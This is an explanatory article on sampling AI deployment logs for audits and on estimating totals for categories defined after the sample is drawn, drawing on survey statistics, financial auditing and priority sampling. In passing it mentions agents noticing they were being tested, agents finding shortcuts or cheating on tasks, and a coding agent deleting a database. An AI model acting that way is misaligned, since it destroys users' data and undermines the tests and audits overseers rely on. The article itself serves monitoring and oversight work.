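# Sampling AI deployment logs for audit and estimating totals for categories defined later

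## Counting in a log too large to read

A log is the full record of how a deployed AI system has been used. To audit the system by sampling, people read a small part of the log and draw conclusions about the rest. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, lists what a log can contain: what users typed, what the model answered, its written reasoning, the tools it called, what those tools returned, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

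Nobody can read the full log of a popular system. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The service has grown a good deal since. Kantrowitz reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead.

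The problem arises even in a much smaller log. Suppose a company has a log of 1,000,000 conversations and enough staff to read and label 1,000 of them, which is its review budget. Software first gives every conversation a risk score, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely it is to involve harm. The staff then draw 1,000 conversations in a way that favours high scores, and read them. Some months later, a colleague asks how many of the million conversations contained a kind of behaviour that nobody had in mind when the sample was drawn. The staff would like to answer from the 1,000 they have already read.

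### Units, totals and estimates

A unit is what the staff draw and count. It can be a message, a conversation, a user or an agent run (one attempt by an AI agent at a task). Two teams could correctly report very different rates from the same log if they chose different units. For example, if every conversation has 40 messages, and one conversation in a hundred contains a single dangerous answer, then 1% of conversations are dangerous but only 0.025% of messages are, a fortyfold difference.

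The unit drawn can also differ from the unit counted. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a survey of newborns, in which the statistician may draw households, question a parent, and report on the baby. Similarly, for OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), analysts drew 0.1% of a group of users, and a classifier then sorted those users' messages into categories. In the million-conversation log, the conversation is both the unit drawn and the unit counted.

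The total of a class is the number of units in the log that belong to it, say 1,000 conversations. Its prevalence is the share of units that belong to it, here 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. (Platforms that show the same item to many people often work with the share of views instead.)

The inclusion probability of a unit is the chance that it enters the sample. Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* gives the example of a statistician who draws 25 students at random from a school of 100. Each student has an inclusion probability of 25/100 = 1/4, so each sampled student represents four in the school. If 10 of the 25 have applied to science programmes, the estimate for the whole school is 4 × 10 = 40. An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at a total. The estimator in this example counts each sampled unit as 1 divided by its inclusion probability, and the result is called the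 inverse-probability estimate.

Statistics Canada calls the 4 a design weight, but computer scientists who work on sampling usually use "weight" to mean a positive number, fixed before the draw, that governs how likely a unit is to enter the sample. A risk score can serve as this kind of weight. From here on, "weight" has the computer scientists' meaning.

Suppose a log has four conversations, one of them bad, and a reviewer can read only one of them, chosen at random. Each conversation has an inclusion probability of 1/4, so she counts the one she reads as four conversations. Her estimate of the number of bad conversations is 4 if she draws the bad one and 0 if she draws any of the others. No draw gives the right answer, which is 1, but the average over the four possible draws is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. The estimator is therefore unbiased, which means that it is correct on average over all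 the samples the procedure could have produced, though any single estimate can be badly off.

The variance measures how far off the estimate tends to be. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own average, here (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.7, and is easier to interpret because its unit is conversations rather than squared conversations. With a budget of two reviews, the estimate is 2 for half of the possible draws and 0 for the other half. It is still right on average, and the standard deviation falls to 1.

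All of this depends on probability sampling, which requires all units to have "known and positive inclusion probabilities" (Statistics Canada, *Sampling*). The probabilities can differ, so a reviewer can favour risky conversations as heavily as she likes, provided that she knows every conversation's chance of selection and none is zero.

### Finding bad cases and counting them

People who review logs usually want either to find bad cases or to know how many there are, and they often confuse these goals. Finding a bad case lets somebody ban an account, fix a bug or warn a user. A method that is excellent for finding bad cases can be useless for counting them.

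Two methods from 2026 are clear examples of finding. *PairAudit* (2026) is about people checking the answers of a classifier that sorts items into known classes, such as benign and attack. In the baseline, reviewers check the least confident answers first (an item called benign with probability 0.55 comes well before one at 0.99) and continue until the budget runs out. *PairAudit* changes which items they check within that budget. It measures success by how many more errors they correct for the same number of readings, and the remaining items stay unread.

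*Hodoscope* (2026) ranks the individual actions of AI agents. It favours actions that are common in one group of agents and rarer in the others, and it varies its picks so that the reviewer doesn't keep seeing near-copies. On all three testbeds, the reviewer reached a confirmed problem within the first four actions, after reading less than 5% of an average transcript's text. This is a very good result for detecting whether something is wrong, but it doesn't show how many such problems the log contains.

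Suppose the staff read the 1,000 conversations with the highest risk scores in the million-conversation log and find 300 bad ones. Every conversation below the cut-off had an inclusion probability of zero, so the staff would have read the same 1,000 whether the other 999,000 were all harmless or all bad. The total therefore lies somewhere between 300 and 999,300, and the staff can't narrow that range from what they read.

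Reading the top 1,000 conversations can't show whether bad cases become rarer as the score falls. That assumption may well hold for the harms the score's designers had in mind, but it is weakest for a kind of behaviour that nobody had thought of when they built the score.

Financial auditors have made the distinction into a rule. Auditors of American listed companies work under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. An auditor may pick out items because they are "suspicious, unusual, or particularly risk-prone", but the standard does not class this as sampling, and the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". The British definition, which FRC's *Thematic Review* (2023) quotes, requires that every unit have a chance of selection. (The FRC is the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK.)

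Despite the rule, the FRC's inspectors found several audits in which the paperwork described a random sample but the team had picked items haphazardly, meaning without any structured method. In some of these audits, the mistake may have made the projected errors inaccurate.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that finding a handful of confirmed incidents may be enough for safety monitoring. If a coding agent has deleted a database, the priority is not to miss other cases, and people can manually check the few that turn up. Counting becomes necessary when a decision depends on how common something is, for example when people need to know whether a fix worked or whether a problem is growing each month.

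The same budget can serve both aims. All seven audit firms in the FRC's review let their teams test key items first and then sample from the rest. Dubois and colleagues advise reading rare but important categories at a higher rate, and give the example of mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations are crises, and staff read one in ten of the crises and one in a hundred of the others. Their sample would contain 50 crises among 145 conversations, or 34%. Counting each sampled crisis as 10 conversations and each of the others as 100 gives 500 crises out of 10,000, which is the correct 5%. The team needs a record of its sampling rates to make this correction.

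### Categories that nobody had thought of

If the company knew in advance every category it would ever ask about, and software could recognise each one reliably, it could count matching conversations as they came in instead of sampling. Duffield, Lund and Thorup (2018), in *Priority sampling estimating arbitrary subset sums*, consider this option for internet traffic and reject it because a counter covers only the selections chosen before the measurements began. Nobody can use it to explore the data, or to apply new questions to earlier traffic when the routine ones change.

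Categories that turn up late are common with AI systems. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of AI agents in which error messages showed the agents a file path containing the word "benchmark", revealing that they were being tested. Researchers noticed this only later, and a tally of results would not have helped them count the runs that contained the leak. Kirgis and colleagues expect more surprises of this sort because even rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut that an agent will find. Even a long fixed list of categories, like the 53 into which OpenAI's classifier sorts messages, is a set of counters in this sense.

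Duffield and colleagues propose keeping the whole record of each sampled unit. To estimate the total for a category defined after the sample was drawn, staff identify the stored records that belong to it and add up how much of the full log each one represents. Network engineers used stored samples this way to trace the earlier spread of the Slammer worm once they knew its signature.

The definition can even rest on facts from outside the log. Duffield and colleagues imagine Walmart asking how many days of rain it takes before sales of rain gear jump. The sales records don't include the weather, but each has a place and a date, so an analyst can look it up. Similarly, an AI company that learns a year later that some accounts had been stolen could match its log against a list of them.

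If the entire log has been kept, it is often worth running a new classifier over it when a new question comes up, but people still need to read some of the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues tried to find refusals in agent transcripts by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search caught a few cases, and reading by hand showed that models refuse in many other ways. A language model does better than a word search, but somebody still has to check its labels. It can also be too expensive, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, to have the best models read million-token transcripts several times.

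Keeping whole records has drawbacks. The labels from the first review don't cover the later class, so people may have to read the 1,000 conversations again using the new definition. The stored records must also contain the information needed to apply that definition. For example, to judge whether an agent cheated on a task, a reviewer needs the full instructions that the agent received. Filtering out personal information, which Dubois and colleagues list among the usual steps in preparing a log, can remove details needed to answer a later question. Each record must include its inclusion probability, or enough information to calculate it, so that the reader can tell how many conversations the record represents.

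### One log and three later classes

Suppose that 10,000 of the 1,000,000 conversations have high risk scores, 90,000 medium and 900,000 low. The budget is still 1,000 reviews. After the draw, the company defines three classes, A, B and C. Each has 1,000 members, though the staff don't know this, and the classes differ only in how their members are distributed across the three risk bands.

| Risk score | Conversations | Class A | Class B | Class C |
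|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 900 | 500 | 0 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 90 | 300 | 0 |
| Low | 900,000 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Class A is close to what the score's designers were worried about. It makes up 9% of the high-scoring conversations and about one in 90,000 of the low-scoring ones. The score detects class B less well, and a fifth of class B conversations score low. The score misses class C entirely, so staff who read only high-scoring conversations would never find a case of it, however many they read.

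The simplest way to choose the 1,000 conversations to review is a uniform sample, in which every conversation has the same inclusion probability, 1,000/1,000,000, or one in a thousand. Each class has 1,000 members, so the sample contains on average one member each of classes A, B and C. Because the scores don't affect selection, on average 900 of the 1,000 reviews go to low-scoring conversations and only 10 to the high band, which contains nine-tenths of class A and half of class B.

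## Surveys and financial audits, 1934 to the 1980s

One member of each class in 1,000 reviews is too few to count any class accurately. An obvious improvement is to read high-scoring conversations at a higher rate than low-scoring ones, then correct the estimates for the unequal rates. Survey statisticians worked out how to do this between the 1930s and the 1950s. Financial auditors then adapted those methods to accounting errors, which are rare but can be very large.

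### Stratified sampling and Neyman's allocation

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, discusses an early attempt to keep a sample for questions that nobody had asked yet. The Italian authorities were about to destroy the family sheets from the 1921 census and wanted to save about 15% of them for future research. The statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample averages matched the national averages on several known characteristics, and kept the sheets from those districts.

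A sample that matches the country on birth rates may not match it on other characteristics. Neyman showed that estimates from such samples are generally biased unless the quantity being estimated varies linearly with the matching characteristics. When he plotted average income against birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear.

He recommended stratified sampling, in which the statistician divides the population into groups called strata and draws a random sample from each. The three risk bands in the million-conversation log could serve as strata. To estimate the total for a class, the staff multiply the size of each band by the share of its sampled conversations that belong to the class, then add the three results. This estimate is unbiased however the class is spread across the bands, as long as the staff sample from every band.

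Earlier statisticians had usually sampled every stratum at the same rate, which is called proportional allocation. In the log, it would split the reviews 10, 90 and 900, just as a uniform sample does on average. Neyman dropped this restriction and asked which split gives the smallest variance. If band h has N units, a standard deviation of S among them and n reviews, it contributes approximately N²S²/n to the variance of the estimated total. One more review in the band reduces this by about N²S²/n². At the best split, an extra review must be worth the same in every band, so NS/n must be equal across bands. In other words, the number of reviews in each band should be proportional to its size times its spread:

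n = (total budget) × NS / (sum of NS over all bands).

*Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, notes that Alexander Tchuprow had derived the same rule in 1923, but his paper came to light only after Neyman's. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) still credit Neyman's paper with a pivotal role in turning the mathematics into plans for real surveys.

If a share P of a band has a yes-or-no property, the spread is √(P(1 − P)). Class A makes up 9% of the high band, 0.1% of the medium band and about 0.001% of the low band.

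| Band | Size | Spread for class A | Size × spread | Best number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 0.286 | 2,862 | about 330 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 0.0316 | 2,845 | about 325 |
| Low | 900,000 | 0.00333 | 3,000 | about 345 |

The low band is so large that it gets the most reviews, even though it contains only 10 members of class A. With this split, the standard deviation of the estimate for class A is about 274. Under proportional allocation it is 958, hardly better than with a uniform sample, so almost all of the gain comes from reading the bands at different rates.

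Neyman's rule requires some idea of the spread within each stratum, and he suggested a preliminary inquiry to estimate it. That worked for a survey of the Polish working class, because the characteristics that interested the researchers were all strongly related to the number of workers in a district. But he saw that Gini and Galvani couldn't have used the rule, since they didn't know what later researchers would want to study. Adjusting the sample sizes for the wrong spreads can give a larger variance than not adjusting them, so he wrote that the best one can do in that situation is to sample in proportion to the sizes of the strata.

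This is a serious objection to favouring risky conversations in a sample meant for later classes, and the results for class C in the log support it. As a compromise, statisticians sometimes split the sample between proportional and Neyman allocation, which amounts to mixing in a uniform sample. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that small changes in the split matter little near the optimum.

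Neyman also advised against always leaving out strata in which the people being studied are rare. If workers make up 60% of the people in one group of districts and 5% in another, the second group may still contain as many workers in total, and their family conditions may be very different. The same is true of low-scoring conversations, which include a fifth of class B.

### Sampling in proportion to size

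In a stratified sample, every unit in a band has the same chance of selection. In 1943, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau developed the theory for a design in which each cluster of people, such as a county, has a chance proportional to its size. Interviewers then sample people within each chosen cluster at a rate that gives every person the same overall chance.

Giving users with more conversations a higher chance of selection can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose three users have 10, 30 and 60 conversations, and a reviewer has time to read everything from one user. She draws one user at random, with chances of 10%, 30% and 60%, and divides the number of bad conversations she finds by that user's chance. If the users have 1, 3 and 6 bad conversations, her estimate is 10, the correct total, whichever user she draws. With equal chances, her estimate would be 3,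 9 or 18.

Suppose instead that the users have 6, 3 and 1 bad conversations, so that the lightest user has the most. Sampling in proportion to size then gives an estimate of 60, 10 or 1.7. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard deviation is 17, compared with 6 when all users have an equal chance of selection. Using a poor guide to set the chances of selection is therefore worse than using none, as Neyman had warned about strata.

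Hansen and Hurwitz (1949), in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, recalled that selection in proportion to size is "sometimes profitable" and looked for the probabilities that give the smallest variance for a given cost. Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, advise taking more of the sample from strata where data are cheap to collect. In an AI log, this would mean sampling short chats more heavily than agent transcripts that take an hour to read.

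### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of the estimator in 1952. It is usually named after them, although R. D. Narain had proposed it a year earlier. It is the inverse-probability estimate from the example of the 25 students, except that each unit can have its own inclusion probability.

Let y be the quantity that the staff want to add up, and let p be a unit's inclusion probability. For counting, y is 1 for a member of the class and 0 for anything else. Let I be 1 if the unit enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is the sum of y/p over the sample, which is the same as the sum of I × y/p over the whole log. Since I is 1 with probability p, its average over all possible samples is p. The proof that the estimator is unbiased therefore takes two lines:

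Estimate = Σ I × y/p

Average of the estimate = Σ p × y/p = Σ y = the true total.

The proof assumes only that p is correct and is above zero for every unit whose y isn't zero. It holds even if the risk score is poor or the staff don't select conversations independently of one another.

The variance does depend on how the selections are related. In general, as Montaquila and Kalton set out, its formula includes the chance that each pair of units enters the sample together. Poisson sampling avoids this complication. Software decides on each conversation separately, as if it tossed a biased coin with probability p of heads. I has a variance of p(1 − p), so I × y/p has a variance of p(1 − p) × y²/p² = y²(1 − p)/p. Cohen, Duffield and colleagues (2008), in *Stream sampling for variance-optimal estimation of subset sums*, use the same expression in the form y²(1/p − 1). Because the coin tosses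 are independent, the variances add up:

Variance of the estimate = Σ y²(1 − p)/p, summed over the whole log.

The staff can't calculate this sum because they don't know y for the conversations they haven't read. But the sum is also a total, so they can estimate it the same way, by adding up y²(1 − p)/p² over the sample.

The drawback of Poisson sampling is that the number of reviews varies. If the expected number is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32, so the staff should be prepared for 1,060 reviews or so. (Computer scientists later found efficient ways to draw a weighted sample of fixed size.)

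### Groups defined after the draw

Survey statisticians use the word "domain" for a subgroup that they want to estimate separately. *Domain Estimation Using Linear Regression* (Hidiroglou and Patak, 2004) distinguishes domains chosen before a survey from those chosen after it. A category defined after the logs are sampled is a domain of the second kind. James Durbin in 1958 and H. O. Hartley in 1959 developed a unified theory for domains that needs only the existing formulas for totals.

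The method sets y to zero for every unit outside the group and changes nothing else. The inclusion probabilities stay the same because the software set them from risk scores, without using group membership. The two-line proof and the variance formula therefore still hold for the new y. The same 1,000 records can give unbiased estimates for classes A, B and C in turn.

The quantity can also be an amount for each conversation, such as the money users lost or the number of files an agent deleted. In *On the variance of subset sum estimation*, Szegedy and Thorup (2007) consider a sample drawn using one weight and later used to estimate the total of a different quantity. The estimate remains unbiased, but they stress that when a few units account for most of the total, units with a large value of the new quantity should also have had a large weight in the draw.

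People sometimes mistakenly delete everything outside the group before they calculate the standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the estimate). *Subsets and subpopulations in survey inference* (2021) gives an example with a sample of all the schools in 15 Californian districts, only eight of which had a high school. The estimated number of high-school students was 535,595 with or without the deletion. The correct standard error was 226,717, but deleting the other schools first reduced it to 190,846. The software then treated the number of districts with high schools as fixed at eight, although another sample of 15 districts could have included more or fewer.

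The same thing can happen in an AI log if staff sample users and read all their conversations. Users with no cases must stay in the calculation as zeros. If software selected each conversation separately by Poisson sampling, conversations with y = 0 can be deleted without harm because they add nothing to the variance formula.

### Errors for the three classes

With a uniform sample, every conversation has p = 1/1,000. Each member of a class adds (1 − p)/p = 999 to the variance of the estimated total, so a class of 1,000 has a variance of 999,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,000, which means the error is typically as large as the total. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing no member of such a class.

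Now suppose the company expects to read 400 high-scoring, 300 medium-scoring and 300 low-scoring conversations. The inclusion probabilities are 1/25, 1/300 and 1/3,000, so a class member found in the high band counts as 25 conversations, one in the medium band as 300, and one in the low band as 3,000. The members in each band add 24, 299 and 2,999 apiece to the variance. For class A, the calculation is

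900 × 24 + 90 × 299 + 10 × 2,999 = 21,600 + 26,910 + 29,990 = 78,500,

which gives a standard deviation of about 280. The table shows the results for all three classes, along with the best that the company could have done if it had known the class in advance and divided the reviews to suit it.

| Class | Standard deviation, uniform sample | Standard deviation, 400/300/300 | Standard deviation, best split for that class |
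|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 280 | 278 |
| B | 1,000 | 838 | 659 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,732 | 948 |

The company's split is nearly ideal for class A. (With fixed numbers of reviews in each band instead of Poisson sampling, the standard deviation would be 277, compared with 274 for Neyman's optimum.) The staff would have to read nearly 13 times as many conversations to reach the same precision with a uniform sample.

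The result for class B is harder to see from the sample. On average, the staff find 21 members of class B, but 20 of them come from the high band and together represent only 500 conversations. The 200 low-scoring members cause 85% of the variance (599,800 out of 701,500). In about 94% of samples, the staff find none of these 200, and the estimate averages about 800. In the rest, they usually find one, which adds 3,000 to the estimate. The average over all samples is exactly 1,000, but the staff get an estimate near 1,000 only when they miss all 200 and overestimate the rest of the class.

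All members of class C are in the low band, so the variance of its estimated total is 1,000 × 2,999, and a uniform sample would have served the company better. The staff find no cases of the class in about 72% of samples, and when they find a single case, they estimate a total of 3,000.

### When the size of the group is known

Sometimes the staff know how many units a group contains without having read them. Suppose they know from the log's metadata that 50,000 conversations were in Portuguese, and the company wants to know how many of these contain wrong medical advice from the model. A uniform sample of one in 1,000 should contain about 50 Portuguese conversations, but this one contains 60, and 6 of those have wrong advice. The inverse-probability estimate is 6 × 1,000 = 6,000. Since the staff know that the sample has too many Portuguese conversations, they can instead multiply the share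 with wrong advice by the known total, which gives 6/60 × 50,000 = 5,000.

This is a ratio estimate. In general, the staff multiply the inverse-probability estimate by the group's true size and divide by its estimated size. Post-stratification applies the same correction to several groups that together cover the log, such as all the languages, and adds up the results. Hidiroglou and Patak cite Durbin's argument for such corrections, which is that a statistician throws away information by ignoring that chance has produced a larger sample than expected.

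The correction helps a great deal with common properties and very little with rare ones. If 90% of the Portuguese conversations have a property, the standard deviation falls from about 6,700 to about 2,100. If 10% have it, the standard deviation falls only from about 2,240 to 2,120. For a property found in one conversation in a thousand, the difference is negligible. The ratio is also slightly biased, and Hidiroglou and Patak warn that the bias can be significant when the sample contains very few members of the group.

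### Dollar-unit sampling

Auditing a company's ledger is similar to auditing an AI log. The ledger may contain many thousands of invoices, nearly all of them correct, and checking one can take hours. In the early 1960s, the accountant Kenneth Stringer and the statistician Frederick Stephan developed what became known as dollar-unit or monetary-unit sampling for Stringer's firm.

The auditor treats each recorded dollar as the unit, draws dollars at random, and checks the invoice each one belongs to. Suppose a ledger has a recorded total of $10 million and the auditor draws 100 dollars, one from each successive $100,000. A $20,000 invoice then has an inclusion probability of 1/5, and any invoice at or above the threshold of $100,000 is certain to be in the sample.

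If the $20,000 invoice is worth only $15,000, it is overstated by 25%, a fraction that auditors call the taint. The auditor projects an error of 25% of the $100,000 interval, or $25,000. Inverse-probability estimation gives the same result, because the $5,000 error is divided by the invoice's 1/5 probability of selection.

Recorded value is a sensible weight for finding overstatements, because an invoice can't be overstated by more than the amount recorded, but it is a bad weight for finding understatements. An invoice recorded at $100 that should have been $50,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of being selected, and an unrecorded invoice has no chance.

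Election auditors borrowed the idea from financial auditing. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain. It also notes that errors in both fields are typically zero or small but can be large.

### Few cases or none

Most audit samples from a good ledger contain no errors. The estimated error is then zero, but the auditor can't conclude that the whole ledger is correct. She needs an upper bound on the error she could have missed.

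Suppose a share q of all the dollars is wrong. The chance that n randomly drawn dollars are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq is about 3. If q were larger than 3/n, the chance of drawing no errors would be less than 5%. An auditor who finds no errors can therefore take 3/n as an upper bound on q with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 100 dollars drawn from the $10 million ledger are all correct, the bound is 3%, or $300,000.

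The rule also applies to the AI log. If the staff read a uniform sample of 1,000 conversations and find no case of some behaviour, its prevalence is at most about 0.3%, or 3,000 conversations. For a Poisson sample with unequal probabilities, a safe bound is 3 divided by the smallest inclusion probability, since all the missed cases could be in the part of the log that the staff read least. With the 400/300/300 split, this gives 3 × 3,000 = 9,000 conversations. The split makes the company's estimate for class A much more precise, but it triples the bound for unexpected behaviours.

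The usual normal 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) is unreliable here. If the sample has no cases, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. For class C under the 400/300/300 split, this happens in 72% of samples, and the interval contains the true total in only 28%. Even with a uniform sample, it contains the true total only 63% of the time.

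The normal method still gives upper limits that are too low when reviewers find a few cases. For a uniform sample of one in 1,000, the next table compares the method's one-sided 95% upper limits with those from the Poisson distribution, which is accurate for rare events.

| Cases found | Estimate | Upper limit, normal method | Upper limit, Poisson distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
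| 1 | 1,000 | 2,640 | 4,740 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 5,850 | 7,750 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 15,200 | 16,960 |

The bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original sample and measures how much their estimates vary, has the same problem. Romano and Wolf point out that if the original sample is all zeros, every new sample will be too, so the interval again has no width and misses the true average. They also show that for any sample size, the probability of this outcome approaches 1 as errors become rarer.

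An auditor also has to allow for partial errors. Stringer's bound starts from the limit for a clean sample and adds an amount for each error, in proportion to its taint. For a sample of 100 dollars, the limit is 3% with no errors and about 4.75% with one dollar that is completely wrong. If the only error is the invoice with the 25% taint, the bound is 3% + 0.25 × 1.75%, or about 3.44%. That is $344,000 on the ledger, compared with a best estimate of $25,000. With several errors, the auditor ranks them from largest taint to smallest, multiplies each successive increase in the limit by the corresponding taint, and adds the results to the clean-sample limit.

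Practitioners adopted Stringer's bound well before there was much theoretical justification for it. The National Research Council's *Statistical Models and Analysis in Auditing* (1989) surveyed methods for this kind of data, which has many exact zeros and a few positive amounts. Romano and Wolf mention a 1992 paper by Peter Bickel that gives some justification for the bound, but they found none of the paper's methods both safe and efficient. Researchers are still looking for tighter limits, and *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* compares Stringer's bound with one whose shape depends on the data.

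### Audits that stop when the answer is precise enough

All these limits assume that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. She might prefer to check invoices one at a time and stop once she knows enough. If she recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every invoice and stops when it looks good, the interval she stops at will miss the true value more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance to miss.

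Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, solve this with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each check, with at most a 5% chance that any of them excludes the true value. The auditor can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

They build the intervals from imaginary bets. For every possible value of the misstated share of the ledger, say 2%, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that 2% is wrong. After checking an invoice, the auditor divides its error, as a share of the ledger's value, by the chance of drawing that invoice. If the true share is 2%, this number equals on average the part of the 2% the auditor hasn't yet found, so the game is fair. A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The auditor therefore discards each value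 whose gambler reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval.

This works for any rule for choosing the next invoice, but some rules narrow the interval faster. The ideal rule would draw invoices in proportion to the dollar error in each, which nobody knows. Shekhar and colleagues consider two substitutes, recorded value and recorded value multiplied by an AI system's prediction of the misstated fraction. In their simulations, sampling by recorded value gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four settings, and multiplying by predictions within 10% of the truth narrowed them further.

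The second rule requires predictions guaranteed to be accurate to within a known margin, which an auditor facing a new company won't usually have. Shekhar and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the predictions out of the selection and using them afterwards to correct the estimate. The correction is zero on average however accurate the predictions are, so it can't introduce bias. Its size depends on how well the predictions have matched the invoices checked so far. In the simulations, good predictions saved many checks, and poor ones came to have little effect on the estimate.

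*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies similar bets to checking the labels in a dataset, with strata that reviewers can sample at different rates. The upper limit holds for every possible set of labels, including labels reviewers haven't seen. To guarantee this, the method caps each bet according to the most extreme result the next draw could produce. A large stratum that reviewers rarely sample can produce very extreme results, so bets must be smaller and the limit falls more slowly.

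## Priority sampling of internet traffic, 2002 to 2007

Poisson sampling makes estimation easy, but the number of units to review is random. In the early 2000s, AT&T researchers who had to sample internet traffic developed priority sampling, which selects a fixed number of units and still gives simple, unbiased estimates. Like auditors of AI logs, they wanted to use their samples to estimate totals for categories defined later.

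### Traffic records and the Slammer worm

Internet routers can keep a record of each flow, which is a group of related packets of data, such as a file transfer or an email. The record lists the sender's and receiver's addresses, the type of application, and the number of packets and bytes.

*Sampling for Passive Internet Measurement* (Duffield, 2004) reports that a large internet provider may collect data from tens of thousands of network connections, and that a single fast connection could produce hundreds of gigabytes of flow records a day. Adding records together or filtering them would have reduced the volume, but both methods, like counters, work only for traffic features chosen in advance, so engineers needed sampling.

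The Slammer worm, a malicious program that copied itself from computer to computer, shows why it is useful to be able to measure categories of traffic defined after the data was collected. The worm spread in 404-byte packets sent to port 1434 using UDP, one of the internet's two main protocols for carrying data between programs. A port number directs a packet to the right program on the receiving computer. Flow records already included the protocol, port and packet size, so once engineers knew this signature, they could pick out the worm's earlier traffic from a database of sampled flows.

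A uniform sample of flows measures traffic poorly because a few very large flows carry most of the bytes. Priority sampling therefore weighted each flow by its size in bytes, so larger flows were more likely to be sampled.

### Threshold sampling

Their first method was threshold sampling, a form of Poisson sampling. The engineer fixes a threshold τ in advance. Software keeps every unit whose weight w is at least τ, and keeps a lighter unit with probability w/τ. To estimate a group's total weight, the engineer adds up the sampled units in it, counting each heavy unit at its own weight and each light one at w ÷ (w/τ) = τ. Each sampled unit therefore counts as max(w, τ).

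Duffield and colleagues show that no other set of probabilities with the same expected sample size gives a smaller total variance, meaning the sum of the variances of all the units' estimated weights. Keeping a unit of weight w with probability p adds p to the expected sample size, and the variance of the unit's estimated weight is w²(1/p − 1). The engineer chooses a factor β for how much variance counts relative to sample size, and minimises p + βw²(1/p − 1). The minimum is at p = w√β, or at p = 1 if w√β is more than 1. Since √β is the same for every unit, writing it as 1/τ gives the threshold rule.

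Suppose five conversations have weights 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and a reviewer has time to read two. With a threshold of 8, the first conversation is always sampled and the others have probabilities of 4/8, 2/8, 1/8 and 1/8, so the expected number of reviews is exactly 2. In about 29% of draws the sample contains only one conversation, and in about 25% it contains at least three.

Thorup (2013) explains in *Bottom-k and Priority Sampling, Set Similarity and Subset Sums with Minimal Independence* that a variable sample size is a problem when capacity is limited. If software discards the extra units whenever the sample gets too large, the selections are no longer independent, and the formulas need to allow for that. If the engineer leaves spare room instead, most of it is wasted. Duffield and colleagues suggest that someone who can't exceed k units might aim for an expected k − 2√k, which is about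 937 for a limit of 1,000 reviews.

### Priority sampling step by step

Priority sampling sets the threshold after the random draws, at the level that admits exactly k units:

1. For each unit, draw a random number α uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the unit's priority, w/α.
3. Keep the k units with the highest priorities.
4. Set τ to the next-highest priority, the (k + 1)th.
5. Estimate the weight of each kept unit as max(w, τ) and the weight of every other unit as zero.

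The table applies these steps to the same five conversations, with k = 2.

| Conversation | Weight w | Draw α | Priority w/α | Estimated weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 (sets τ) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | | | 15 | 3.5 |

The reviewer reads conversations 1 and 3. Conversation 2 has the third-highest priority, so τ = 5, and nobody needs to read it. The estimated total weight is 10 + 5 = 15, while the true total is 18. (The last column estimates the number of conversations instead of their total weight.)

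Heavy units usually have high priorities, but a light unit with a small α can have a higher one. If one unit weighs r times as much as another, the lighter one has the higher priority with probability 1/(2r). Conversation 3 has half the weight of conversation 2, so it had a one in four chance of getting the higher priority.

To make estimates later, the staff need only the sampled records, their weights and the single number τ.

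Survey statisticians had studied this selection method before the AT&T researchers did. Daliri, Freire and colleagues, in *Simple Analysis of Priority Sampling*, point to a 1998 paper by Ohlsson, who called it sequential Poisson sampling. *Stream Aggregation Through Order Sampling* (2017) traces it to a 1997 paper by Rosén on order sampling, a family of methods in which the sampler gives every unit a random number, ranks the units by that number, and keeps those at one end of the ranking.

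### Why the estimates are right on average

The threshold now depends on the random draws, so it isn't obvious that the estimates are still unbiased. A unit's exact inclusion probability depends in a complicated way on all the weights in the log, so the staff can't simply apply the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Duffield and colleagues avoid calculating this probability by considering one unit at a time and treating every other unit's draw as fixed.

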